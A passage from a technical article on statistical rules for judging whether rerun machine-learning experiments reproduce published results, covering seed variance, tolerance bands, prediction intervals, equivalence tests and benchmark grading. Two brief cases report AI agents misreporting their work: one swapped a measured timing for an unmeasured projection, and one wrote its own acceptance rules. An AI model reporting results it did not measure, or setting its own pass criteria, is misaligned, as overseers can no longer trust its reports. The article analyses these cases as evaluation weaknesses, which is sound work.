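The formula also lets a team calculate an upper limit on the standard deviation before running anything. For a model with accuracy p and independent errors on n problems, the limit is √(p(1 − p)/n). One small reasoning model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested solves 28.7% of the 30 AIME'24 problems, which gives a limit of 8.3 points, and the measured standard deviation was 4.8. On MATH500, where the model scores 84.9%, the limit is 1.6 points and the measured value was 0.3. The measured values are lower because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that the standard deviation between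 seeds generally ranges from 5 to 15 points. It cannot exceed 9.1 points on 30 independently answered problems, so the 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

Averaging over several runs reduces the variation on small tests, but slowly. If single runs on AIME'24 have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs can differ for this reason, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds.

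The ceiling does not hold when training is unstable. After only four passes through the data, Jordan's formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56. Fine-tuning on small datasets can be much less stable. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a method that adapts an image-and-text model by training its prompt, as SharpZO does, but for finding objects in images. Over three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. Test-set size does not explain the variation, since a dataset with 500 test images had one of the largest relative spreads and one with 34 had the smallest.

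Larger models can be unstable too. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports results for a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned using methods that AI agents devised. Most standard deviations between seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A spread measured for one metric may therefore not apply to another, even in the same runs.

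| Experiment | What changed | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 passes (Jordan) | Seed | 60,000 | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 passes (Jordan) | Seed | 60,000 | 0.56 points |
| ImageNet fine-tuning (Picard) | Seed | 50 | about 0.1 points |
| Language-model fine-tuning (*ParetoRSI-Gym*) | Seed | 3 | 0.7 to 6.9 points |
| Object detection with little data (*Your Model Already Knows*) | Seed | 3 | 12% to 43% of the mean |
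| Reasoning model on AIME'24 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Seed | 10 | 4.8 points |
| Same model on MATH500 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Seed | 3 | 0.3 points |
| Four models on AIME'24, greedy, BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) | Hardware and batch size | 12 | 1.7 to 9.2 points |

Results from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, are harder to summarise with a standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that in video games, a few runs often score far higher than the rest and pull up the mean. It therefore uses the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

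Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score across the games. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, and that even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The expected median also depended on the number of runs. For one algorithm, it differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while the algorithm's advantage over a rival was 0.08. A team that uses more runs than the original paper may therefore be estimating a slightly different expected median.

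### How many runs it takes to estimate a spread

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is itself uncertain. Belz gives formulas that together put its standard error at about

σ / √(2(n − 1))

where σ is the true standard deviation and n is the number of runs. The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve.

Suppose five faithful runs of SharpZO gave 78.1%, 79.0%, 79.6%, 80.2% and 80.6% (invented figures). Their mean is 79.5%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 3.92. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.98, so the standard deviation is 0.99 points. The standard error of this standard deviation is 0.99/√8, or 0.35 points. The table shows how this uncertainty shrinks with more runs. Its last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation when the measured one is 1 point.

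| Runs | Standard error, as a share of σ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 to 6.3 points |
| 5 | 35% | 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| 10 | 24% | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| 30 | 13% | 0.8 to 1.3 points |
| 100 | 7% | 0.9 to 1.2 points |

Three runs, a common number in the studies above, can show that a result varies but give only a poor estimate of how much. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to 10% requires 51 runs. These would take less than four hours on an H100 for SharpZO on EuroSAT, but almost 4,900 hours for a target that needs 96 hours per run. Five reference runs are a compromise, and any tolerance band based on them has to allow for the uncertainty in their spread.

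The range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest result, is easier to calculate, but it grows with the number of runs. It averages 2.3 standard deviations for five runs and 4.1 for 30, so ranges from different numbers of runs are not comparable. Wang and colleagues used the range of their five reference values to sort their 1,029 targets. For 701 targets, the range was at most 10% of the published score, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4%.

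To measure the effect of a different machine or library, Belz recommends repeating the experiment first with every condition the same, then with the machine or library changed. If both sets have the same number of runs, the difference between their spreads indicates how much variation the change adds. The team should also compare the averages, because a change like Ollama's hidden penalty can move every run by the same amount and leave the spread at zero.

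### What fixing the seed achieves

Fixing the seed helps programmers find bugs, because they can make a change that should have no effect and check that the result stays the same. It also helps when the original code, seed and software environment are available. If a rerun then matches the original result to the last digit, it almost certainly repeated the same computation, though the code may still differ from the paper's description. But a fixed seed gives only one draw of the random variation, so ten identical results don't show how much the result would change with another seed.

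Setting a random seed does not control the order in which cuDNN, a GPU library, adds numbers. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) cites an experiment in which Morin and Willetts trained 50 image classifiers with the same and different seeds. GPU arithmetic accounted for about 74% of the spread in accuracy, a result similar to Summers and Dinneen's. Users can switch cuDNN to a fixed order of operations, but this made it about 15% slower in Summers and Dinneen's tests.

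The same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a test of random number generation in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, on five types of GPU. Lists of up to 40,960 numbers were identical on all five, but at 40,961 numbers the oldest chip's list differed from the others. A team that writes its own code has even less use for the original seed, since its program will probably draw random numbers in a different order.

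Users may have no control over the batch when a model runs on a company's servers. The servers process requests from many users together, so other people's traffic can change the order of additions and therefore the answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identified this as a main reason such models' answers vary even with greedy decoding. Special GPU routines can make the output identical whatever else is in the batch, but they are somewhat slower, and only the operator of the servers can install them.

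## Setting a numerical tolerance band

A tolerance band has a centre, which may be the published value or the mean of several reference runs, and a half-width, which is the distance from the centre to either limit. The simplest rules for setting the band use only the published value, while better ones also use an estimate of how much results vary between faithful runs.

### A fixed percentage of the published value

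A relative band accepts a result y if it differs from the published value p by no more than a fixed share r of that value:

|y − p| ≤ r · |p|

Salunkhe and colleagues use r = 0.05 in RECLAIM when a paper gives no tolerance of its own. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) count a number within 5% of the published one as "reproduced" and one within 10% as "close". They had an AI agent redo the analyses behind 2,190 claims in 20 papers on cancer statistics. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on 3.5% and failed on 19.2%.

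Raising the limit from 5% to 10% would have lifted that success rate only to 80.8%. No tolerance could have fixed most of the failures, because 251 of the 420 involved problems with the data, usually records that the team could not obtain. These papers mostly compute statistics from fixed records, so their results don't depend on a random seed. But in machine learning, results vary even between faithful runs, so more of them may fall near the limit.

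A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the reported value is far more lenient for some numbers than for others. If a paper reports 95% accuracy, a 5% tolerance accepts anything from 90.25% to 99.75%. At the lower limit, the error rate is 9.75%, nearly double the published 5%. If the paper reports the error rate instead, the same tolerance accepts only errors from 4.75% to 5.25%, or accuracies from 94.75% to 95.25%. A run with 94% accuracy therefore passes if the paper reports accuracy but fails if it reports error. For an accuracy p, the band is p/(1 − p) times as wide when the tolerance applies to accuracy as when it applies to error, or 19 times as wide at 95%.

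The width of a percentage tolerance band depends on whether the percentage is taken of the perplexity or of the loss, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For the LayerNorm Scaling target perplexity of 25.76, a tolerance of 5% of the perplexity gives a band from 24.47 to 27.05, while 5% of the loss gives a perplexity band from 21.90 to 30.30.

A tolerance of 5% of the published value ignores run-to-run variation. It is too loose for the TAMI target, an average precision of 98.89%, because it accepts anything above 93.95% even though five seeds gave results within 0.04 points of each other. It is too strict for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. For a small reasoning model that averages 28.7%, the band runs from 27.3% to 30.1%, so a single run passes only if it solves exactly nine problems, which about a quarter of faithful runs would do. If the published value is zero,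 as it is for 21 of the targets that Wang and colleagues use, only an exact match passes.

### A fixed number of points

An absolute band accepts any result within a fixed distance δ of the published value:

|y − p| ≤ δ

A tolerance band set in absolute percentage points gives the same verdict whether the paper reports accuracy or error, because a one-point change in accuracy is also a one-point change in error. Unlike a relative band, it also keeps its width when the published value is zero.

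A sensible δ for one experiment can be useless for another. For the fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that Jordan measured, one point is almost seven standard deviations, so a band of ±1 point would accept results with serious mistakes. For the model that averages 28.7% on AIME'24, the same band runs from 27.7% to 29.7%. No single run can score in that range, because eight correct answers out of 30 give 26.7% and nine give 30%.

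If a team knows the standard deviation σ of a single run, it can calculate δ. Suppose the published figure is the mean of m runs and the reproduction is the mean of k runs. The gap between two faithful results then has a standard deviation of σ√(1/m + 1/k), and 95% of such gaps are smaller than

δ = 1.96 · σ · √(1/m + 1/k)

In the SharpZO example, where σ is 1 point, the band for comparing two single runs is ±2.77 points. It narrows to ±2.15 points if the paper averaged five seeds and the rerun used one, and to ±1.24 points if both averaged five.

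If a program gives the same output every time, rounding sets the smallest useful δ. A published 79.42% could have been rounded from any value between 79.415% and 79.425%, so δ should be at least 0.005 percentage points.

### Thresholds taken from the paper's own errors

In some papers, the main result is an error. A paper on a physics-informed neural network, for example, reports how far the network's solution to an equation is from the true solution. A second team needs a solution about as accurate as the reported one, but not an identical error, so the rule can accept any error d up to a threshold τ that reflects the paper's accuracy.

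Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tried this on three such papers. They gave the agent Codex the text of each paper without the authors' code, and had it rebuild the work three times. They then chose 13 figures and fixed a threshold for each before comparing the repeated runs:

- For four solutions of equations, the error had to be at most 1%.
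- For eight coefficients that a network had to infer from data, it had to be at most 10%.
- For the coefficients of one chaotic system, the Lorenz system, it had to be at most 0.1%.

Three runs of 13 figures gave 39 observations, and 37 met their thresholds. The two misses were a solution of the Schrödinger equation, with an error of 4.8%, and a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations, with an error of 16.4%.

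In every run, the agent wrote its own acceptance rule for each target before judging the result. All 158 targets passed by those rules, including those from a fourth paper that had no suitable figures for the threshold test. Across the three runs of each paper, the agent chose the same kind of rule for only 36 of 50 claims. Writing down the rule in advance is therefore not enough if whoever has to pass the test also chooses the rule.

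Hans and Bilionis also express each result as a distance from its threshold, which they call headroom:

h = log₁₀(τ / d)

A headroom of 0 means the error equals the threshold, and each additional unit means an error ten times smaller. For one coefficient in Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the three runs had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, so their headrooms were 0.14, 1.85 and 2.85. All three pass, although the largest error is about 500 times the smallest. A band centred on any one of these errors would have rejected the other two unless it was extremely wide.

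The choice of the threshold τ is the weak point. The paper on inferred coefficients reports errors below 5% with clean data and tests its method with up to 10% noise in the data. Hans and Bilionis adopted 10% as a convention, though they acknowledge that noise in the data is different from error in a coefficient. With a threshold of 5%, the run with an error of 7.3% would have failed. The thresholds also don't account for run-to-run variation. Hans and Bilionis fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that another run would have a 73% to 90% chance of meeting its threshold, depending on the paper.

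### Prediction intervals from reference runs

When nobody knows σ, the people setting the test can make reference runs and compute a prediction interval. Let x̄ be the mean of n reference runs and s their standard deviation. A new faithful run differs from x̄ partly because the new run varies, with variance σ², and partly because x̄ is itself only an estimate, with variance σ²/n. Together these give σ²(1 + 1/n). Since s is also an estimate, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty of small samples. The interval is

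x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

For a 95% interval, t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Reference runs | t | √(1 + 1/n) | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 1.225 | 15.56s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.155 | 4.97s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.095 | 3.04s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.049 | 2.37s |
| 30 | 2.05 | 1.017 | 2.08s |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96s |

The five invented SharpZO runs in the previous section had a mean of 79.5% and a standard deviation of 0.99 points. Their 95% prediction interval is 76.49% to 82.51%, so the second team's 78.1% passes. With only the first three of those runs, the interval would be 75.1% to 82.7%.

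A 95% confidence interval for the mean is too narrow to use as a tolerance band. It estimates where the true mean lies, and a single new run varies more than the mean of several runs. With five reference runs, the interval's half-width is t · s/√n = 1.24s, and it would reject about 32% of faithful runs. The range from the lowest to the highest reference run is also too narrow. A new run falls inside the range of n earlier runs with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 67% for five runs and reaches 95% only with 39.

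Even a correct 95% interval excludes one in 20 faithful runs, half of them because their results are too high. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that their results follow a bell curve. With few runs and a large spread, the interval can include every possible score. For the three models trained to reason in Greek, whose rates of missing answer lines ranged from 3% to 41%, a 95% prediction interval would extend below 0% and above 100%.

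### When the reference runs all agree

If every reference run gives the same number, s is zero and so is the half-width of the interval. This caused errors in *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which AI agents rerun the released code of published papers and answer questions about its output. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. The researchers ran the code for each of 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science three times by hand, and used 95% prediction intervals to grade numerical answers. They chose papers for their low variation, and the answers to only 17 of the 181 questions change between runs. For all the other numerical questions, the interval was a single point.

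At first this hardly mattered, because the best agent in 2024 completed only 21% of tasks at the hardest level, and many attempts failed while installing software. In late 2025, Nicholas Carlini ran the model Claude Opus 4.5 on these tasks with Claude Code, the software that lets it issue commands, and it scored 78%, or 35 of 45. He noticed that some answers marked as failures looked correct. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that the benchmark's maintainers then regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset from a dead link. The score rose to 95%.

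Each task is worth 2.2 points, so the eight regraded tasks account for essentially the whole rise. They failed for two reasons. In some, the reference runs were identical and the agent's answer differed by a tiny floating-point error. In others, the question was ambiguous and the agent gave a valid answer other than the expected one. The maintainers did not report how many tasks fell into each group. Their counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 35 plus 8 is 43, but the 95.5% on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard fits 42 out of 44.

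A later review, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Four were impossible to complete, three had unclear or mistaken questions, one had a wrong reference answer and seven had grading errors. The review counts narrow intervals and multiple valid answers together in those seven. But it also lists five tasks for which its corrected grader accepts more than one answer, and a sixth in which the grader had confused the word "True" with the logical value. If all six were among the seven, narrow intervals would explain only the seventh task and one of the five, where the two accepted answers are the same number with and without rounding. Some of the six may instead be among the ten tasks that the researchers added later, so the intervals could explain more. It would still be wrong to attribute the whole rise from 78% to 95% to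 narrow intervals.

The corrected grader accepts numbers that fall outside the interval by up to about 0.001%, the default tolerance of a standard comparison function. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded. These changes handle floating-point errors, but not larger differences between software versions. In one task, Python 3.12 with newer libraries gave a different answer from the original runs, which used Python 3.6.

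A result can vary even when three runs agree. In another task, all three reference runs gave the same answer, but several agents failed without any visible mistake. Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a different answer comes up in one run out of five, three reference runs will all miss it 51% of the time.

In a separate experiment, Nadgir and colleagues asked people to reproduce results from 20 papers without any reference runs. If a result did not match the published figure after rounding, the person had to run the code twice more and compute a prediction interval from the three results. The next step, if the instructions are read literally, is to check whether the reproduced value falls inside this interval. It always does, because none of three values can be more than 1.15 sample standard deviations from their mean, and the interval extends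 to 4.97. The useful check is whether the published value falls inside, but the reproducer's own runs still set the width, so an unstable implementation gets a wider interval and an easier test.

### Five reference runs and a minimum width

Wang and colleagues avoid a zero-width band by setting a floor, or minimum half-width. For each target, the band around the mean x̄ of the five reference values has a half-width of

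max(2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|)

The band extends above and below the mean by the usual 3.04s or by 1% of the mean, whichever is larger. The 1% applies when s is below about 0.33% of the mean, as it is for 197 of the 1,029 targets. If five reference runs all gave 79.42%, the original CORE-Bench rule would accept only 79.42%, while this rule would accept 78.63% to 80.21%. The wider band allows for floating-point differences and for small hardware or software effects that the five runs did not include.

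The floor is a narrow relative band, so it has the same weaknesses. At 95% accuracy it allows 0.95 points, but if the paper reports the 5% error rate instead, it allows only 0.05 points. It also falls to zero when the reference mean is zero. A small absolute minimum would fix that.

Of the 1,463 original targets, the agents received only those whose published value fell inside the same interval. Missing files, faulty code or a lack of computing power ruled out 251 targets, and the published value fell inside the interval for 1,029 (85%) of the remaining 1,212. The agents therefore never had to match a value that the human runs had not reproduced.

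A target counts as stable if its reference values span at most 10% of the published score, and as variable otherwise. There are 701 stable targets and 328 variable ones. With five values, 3.04s always lies between 1.08 and 1.67 times their range, so the band for a stable target can extend almost 17% of the published score in each direction, more than three times RECLAIM's default. For a variable target with a nonzero published score, the band extends at least 10.8% in each direction.

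### Why noisy experiments get lenient bands

A prediction interval widens with the spread of the reference runs, so it rejects fewer faithful runs but also accepts more faulty ones. Suppose a bug lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%. The table shows the chance that one run of the faulty program passes, assuming that five reference runs estimate the mean and standard deviation exactly and that the floor is 1%.

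| Standard deviation between runs | Half-width of the band | Chance that the faulty run passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.8 points | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.2% |
| 1 point | 3.0 points | 52% |
| 2 points | 6.1 points | 94% |
| 3 points | 9.1 points | 98% |

The bug is equally serious in every row. In the SharpZO example, the third team's faulty program got 76.5%, which is just inside the interval of 76.49% to 82.51%.

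Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in WBMM, a technique for speeding up image models. One target was the time for a full pass through the training data. The agent measured 32.5 seconds, then replaced this with 206 seconds, which it had projected from part of the data. Both numbers fall inside the band, although one is six times the other. The auditor rejected the result only because the execution records showed that the agent had not measured the number it reported.

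Overall, the models did not do much better on the variable targets, despite their wide bands. With the authors' original code, three of the four models succeeded 1 to 3 points more often on variable targets than on stable ones, and the fourth succeeded 2 points less often. With repaired code and instructions, all four did worse on the variable targets. The two groups contain different experiments, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bands. Variable experiments may also be harder to run correctly.

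More reference runs narrow the band, but never below about 1.96σ, because a single new run still varies. To go further, the reproducer has to average several runs. If there are n reference runs and k new ones, the half-width becomes

t · s · √(1/k + 1/n)

With five of each, this is 1.76s. The SharpZO band shrinks to 77.8% to 81.2%, and a program that averages 76.5% fails.

Lowering the confidence level also narrows the band. An 80% interval from five runs has a half-width of 1.68s. Wang and colleagues use this interval as a stricter check, and all four models score lower under it. The narrower band accepts fewer unfaithful runs, but by design it also rejects one faithful run in five.

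### Reporting closeness as a number

Instead of giving a verdict, a team can report how closely the results agree. Belz proposes the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, with a correction for small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) · 100 · s* / x̄

Here n is the number of results, including the original, and s* is the standard deviation s after a separate correction that makes it slightly larger. Belz applies the formula to eight scores for the essay-grading program. Their mean is 0.704 and s* is 0.026, so the ratio is 3.70%, and the correction for sample size raises it to a CV* of 3.82%. A lower CV* means closer agreement. For the two SharpZO results, 79.42% and 78.1%, CV* is 1.67%.

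CV* treats the published score as one measurement among several, and it lets readers compare reproductions of different papers. But a pass-or-fail decision still requires choosing a limit, and CV* depends on the form of the metric, just as a relative band does. If SharpZO had reported error rates, CV* for the same two results would be 6.20.

A single number can also hide the pattern in the results. Four of the eight essay-grading scores are 0.680 or 0.681, and the other four range from 0.722 to 0.732. No score is close to the mean, so 3.82 reflects the gap between two tight groups rather than scatter among similar runs. The individual scores and the conditions that produced them belong in the report too.

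### Equivalence testing

A result inside a prediction interval is consistent with a faithful run, but the experiment may just be too noisy to reveal a fault. An equivalence test instead requires the team to show that the true difference is smaller than a margin Δ, chosen in advance as the largest difference it is willing to ignore. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug acts like the original.

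The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate d, the mean of the new runs minus the mean of the reference runs.
2. Calculate its standard error, s · √(1/k + 1/n), where s now combines the spread of both sets of runs.
3. Form a 90% confidence interval around d. If the whole interval lies between −Δ and Δ, the results are equivalent at the 5% significance level.

Suppose the second SharpZO team makes five runs with a mean of 78.7% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference from the reference mean is −0.8 points, the standard error is 0.63, and the confidence interval runs from −1.97 to 0.37. The team has shown equivalence within 2 points but not within 1.

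A single run cannot show equivalence within 2 points here, because the confidence interval for the difference extends 2.31 points on each side of the estimate. For the 78.1% result, the interval runs from −3.71 to 0.91 points, so the result fails the equivalence test even though it falls within the prediction interval. More noise widens both intervals, which makes the equivalence test harder to pass and the prediction interval check easier.

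To show equivalence within one standard deviation, with an 80% chance of success when there is no real difference, a team needs roughly 18 new runs and 18 reference runs. Each set of 18 would take a little over an hour on an H100 for SharpZO, but about 1,700 hours for a target that needs 96 hours per run. An equivalence test is therefore best suited to experiments that need little compute, and to cases where a false acceptance would do serious damage.

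### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule depends mainly on what the team knows about the spread of results. The last column of the table applies each rule to a single new SharpZO run, assuming a standard deviation of 1 point wherever results vary.

| What the team knows | Rule | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| The result never changes in a fixed software environment | Match the printed digits, with a small floor if the software or hardware differs | 0.005 points, or 0.8 with a 1% floor |
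| Only the published value of a single run | Absolute band, with σ borrowed from similar experiments | 2.77 points |
| The mean and standard deviation of the paper's own runs | Prediction interval around the published mean | 3.04 points for five seeds |
| Results of its own reference runs | Prediction interval around their mean, with a floor | 3.04 points for five runs, 2.08 for thirty |

A tolerance band should be a fixed percentage only when no comparable experiment can supply an estimate of the spread in results. If a benchmark has to use a fixed percentage and accuracy is high, its designers should apply the percentage to the error rate and check that the resulting band is not unreasonably narrow. A claim that an error stays below some limit needs no band, because a reproduction only has to stay below the same limit.

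Using the paper's own spread requires care because authors use "±" for different quantities. One target in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment with people is an accuracy of 56.97 ± 0.52%. If 0.52 is the standard deviation of five runs, a single new run needs a band of ±1.58 points. If it is the standard error of their mean, the standard deviation is 1.16 and the band must be ±3.54 points.

Before running the experiment, the team should compare the half-width with the smallest fault it needs to detect. A natural choice for the size of that fault is the improvement the paper claims. For LayerNorm Scaling, that is 0.97 points of perplexity, so the half-width has to be smaller than 0.97. If the band is too wide, the team can add reference runs or average several new ones. If it can do neither, a matching number is weak evidence, and the team has to judge the reproduction by inspecting how the program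 produced the number or by comparing the method and its baseline in side-by-side runs.

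## Judging orderings and trends instead of exact figures

Running a method and its baseline side by side tests a relational claim, a claim about an ordering, a difference or a trend. Many papers' main claims are relational. The SharpZO paper, for example, argues that its two-stage method improves CLIP's prompts, and the 79.42% it reports is one piece of evidence for that. Other papers report that removing part of a method makes the results worse (an ablation) or that larger models do better (a scaling trend).

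### Why judge the relation, and why not

A difference between two methods often survives changes that would move both of their scores. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, subtracting the result of method B from that of method A gives

Y_A − Y_B = (μ_A − μ_B) + (D_A − D_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

If a new GPU or library shifts both methods' results by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. In the LayerNorm Scaling experiment, the baseline run by the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also beat the published one. Comparing the agent's result with the technique to the published baseline would give a benefit of 1.80, nearly twice the paper's 0.97, but the benefit over the agent's own baseline is only 0.14. This is why Salunkhe and colleagues require agents to measure both sides of a comparison themselves.

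Most readers also care more about how the methods rank than about the exact figures. Someone choosing a way to adapt CLIP to their own photographs wants to know which method is likely to work best, and the exact accuracy on EuroSAT doesn't help much with that.

The cancellation can fail, though, because software sometimes affects one method more than another. In the King Wen study, the relation itself depended on the machine. An ordering is also easy to get by luck, and it doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so a faulty program that delivers half of the real improvement still puts the methods in the right order. A team can even produce the right order by training the baseline badly. If the claim is vague ("comparable quality", "more robust"), the verdict depends on the grader's opinion.

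Relational claims are not always easier to reproduce than exact figures. In the cancer-statistics benchmark of Liu and colleagues, graders accepted a qualitative claim only if the new analysis led to an equivalent conclusion, with no "close" category. The AI agent reproduced 395 of 495 qualitative claims (80%) and 1,299 of 1,695 numerical ones (77%). The numerical rate would have been 58% with a tolerance of 1% and 81% with a tolerance of 10%, so the qualitative standard was about as demanding overall as a tolerance between 5% and 10%. Results varied widely between papers. In a paper on colorectal cancer and age, the agent reproduced 30 of 31 qualitative claims but only 29 of 51 numerical ones. In another, on sex differences in cancer rates, it reproduced 26 of 35 qualitative claims and 114 of 116 numerical ones.

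### How often chance gives the right order

Suppose method A is truly 1.0 point better than method B, and each method's results have a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. With one faithful run of each, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 points. If the difference is normally distributed, A has an 81% chance of coming out ahead. With five runs per method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.51 points, and the chance rises to 98%.

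Suppose a bug disables whatever makes A better, so the two programs perform equally well. A still comes out ahead half the time, so a team that checks only the ordering will wrongly accept the result half the time. Averaging more runs reduces false rejections but doesn't change this false acceptance rate.

The team can require a minimum gap or several orderings at once, so that a reproduction in which A has no advantage is less likely to pass. The table gives the chance of passing each rule, first for a faithful reproduction and then for one in which A has no advantage. The rows with several datasets assume that the gap and spread are the same on each dataset and that the results are independent.

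| Rule | One run per method: faithful / no effect | Five runs per method: faithful / no effect |
|---|---|---|
| A is ahead of B | 81% / 50% | 98% / 50% |
| A is ahead by at least 0.5 points | 67% / 33% | 84% / 16% |
| A is ahead by at least 1.0 point | 50% / 19% | 50% / 2% |
| A is ahead on all five datasets | 35% / 3% | 89% / 3% |
| A is ahead on at least four of five datasets | 76% / 19% | 99% / 19% |
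| A's average lead over five datasets is at least 0.5 points | 84% / 16% | 99% / 1% |

Requiring the full published gap is a mistake, because half of all faithful reproductions fall short of it even when it is exactly right. If the true gap is smaller than the published one, even more will fail. With a threshold halfway between zero and the expected gap, accepting a result when there is no gap is as likely as rejecting one when the expected gap is real. To get both error rates below 5% on a single dataset, the team in this example needs 14 runs per method.

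Requiring A to win on every dataset nearly eliminates accidental passes, but with one run per method it rejects about two-thirds of faithful reproductions. Averaging A's lead across the datasets is much better because it uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. This requires scores on comparable scales, or one dataset with large differences can decide the result.

Pairwise orderings that share a method are not independent. If a paper claims that A beats three rivals and all four methods are equally good, A comes first by chance one time in four, rather than the one time in eight we would expect if the three comparisons were independent.

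*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) combines direction and size in a single grade. AI agents redo analyses from social science papers, and a program grades each number they produce. A number with the wrong sign gets an E, whatever its size. If the sign is right, the grade depends on how far the number is from the published one: A for up to 2%, B for up to 20%, C for up to 40%, D for up to 60% and E beyond that. The same scale could grade a difference between two methods. In the LayerNorm Scaling experiment, a benefit of 0.14 instead of 0.97 has the right sign but is 86% too small, so it would get an E, even though it would pass a rule that checked only the order.

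The comparison also has to be direct. A paper that Liu and colleagues examined attributed the rise of a rare head and neck cancer mainly to cases in the nasal cavity, based on separate significance tests for nasal and other cases. When an AI agent compared the two trends directly, both were rising and the difference was not significant (p = 0.46). Liu and colleagues left the case open because the data were noisy, and a non-significant difference does not prove that the trends are equal. The same error can occur in machine learning when a paper concludes that method A is better than method B because only A is significantly better than a baseline.

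### What PaperBench asks its graders

In PaperBench, a language model called the judge marks each requirement as met or not met. Some requirements concern the code, some concern whether an experiment ran, and some, called Result Match requirements, concern the outcome. The per-paper counts from Starace and colleagues add up to 566 Result Match requirements, or 7% of the 8,316 total, with between 4 and 71 for each paper. Because requirements have different weights, the share of the score that depends on Result Match requirements can differ from 7%.

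The published example comes from a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when someone updates it. It requires the agent's results to show that removing one component, the frequency prior, lowers the average F1 score "for all model, dataset and fine-tuning setups". (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the right cases with fewer false alarms.) Starace and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with another comparison, requiring that one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, earn a higher reward than another, SAC. Neither requirement sets a target figure or a minimum gap.

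The F1 example could mean that the score has to fall in every set-up, or that the average over all of them has to fall. If there were six independent set-ups (an invented number) and removing the component had no effect, the score would fall in all six by chance one time in 64, and the average would fall half the time.

Other requirements can be exact. The instructions to agents include a toy paper that counts the letter r in "strawberry", and a reproduction has to find three. Starace and colleagues do not report how many of the 566 requirements specify an exact figure and how many specify a relation, so readers cannot tell how much of an agent's score depends on each.

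Agents and the judge also get different guidance on how closely results must match. The instructions tell agents that graders will look for the paper's "general trends" and allow "a reasonable margin of error". The judge's standard prompt mentions neither. For a Result Match requirement, the judge must answer, "Does the outcome of the reproduction agree with these results?" The prompt also tells the judge to be strict but sets no numerical tolerance. For some papers, the judge receives extra notes with reference information, which could narrow the question.

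The judge describes what a correct result should look like, compares the agent's files with that description, and scores them 0 or 1. In effect, it sets its own tolerance for each requirement. The agent's results are already in the prompt at that point, so they can influence that tolerance.

To grade a requirement about an ordering or trend, the judge receives the logs, the documentation and the files that the agent's script produced, but not the rest of the source code. A program with no real effect can therefore meet such a requirement by luck. The agent may lose marks for the faulty code under other requirements, but it keeps the credit for the matching result.

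Starace and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on attempts at five papers and found closer agreement on Result Match requirements (F1 of 0.94) than on those about code (0.72). However, an attempt that produced no result is easy to grade as a failure, and the comparison does not separate such cases from close calls. Close calls were probably rare in the main tests. The AI agents of early 2025 met at most 1.4% of Result Match requirements by weight, and the best human attempts at three of the papers met 8.9%.

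### Curves and rankings

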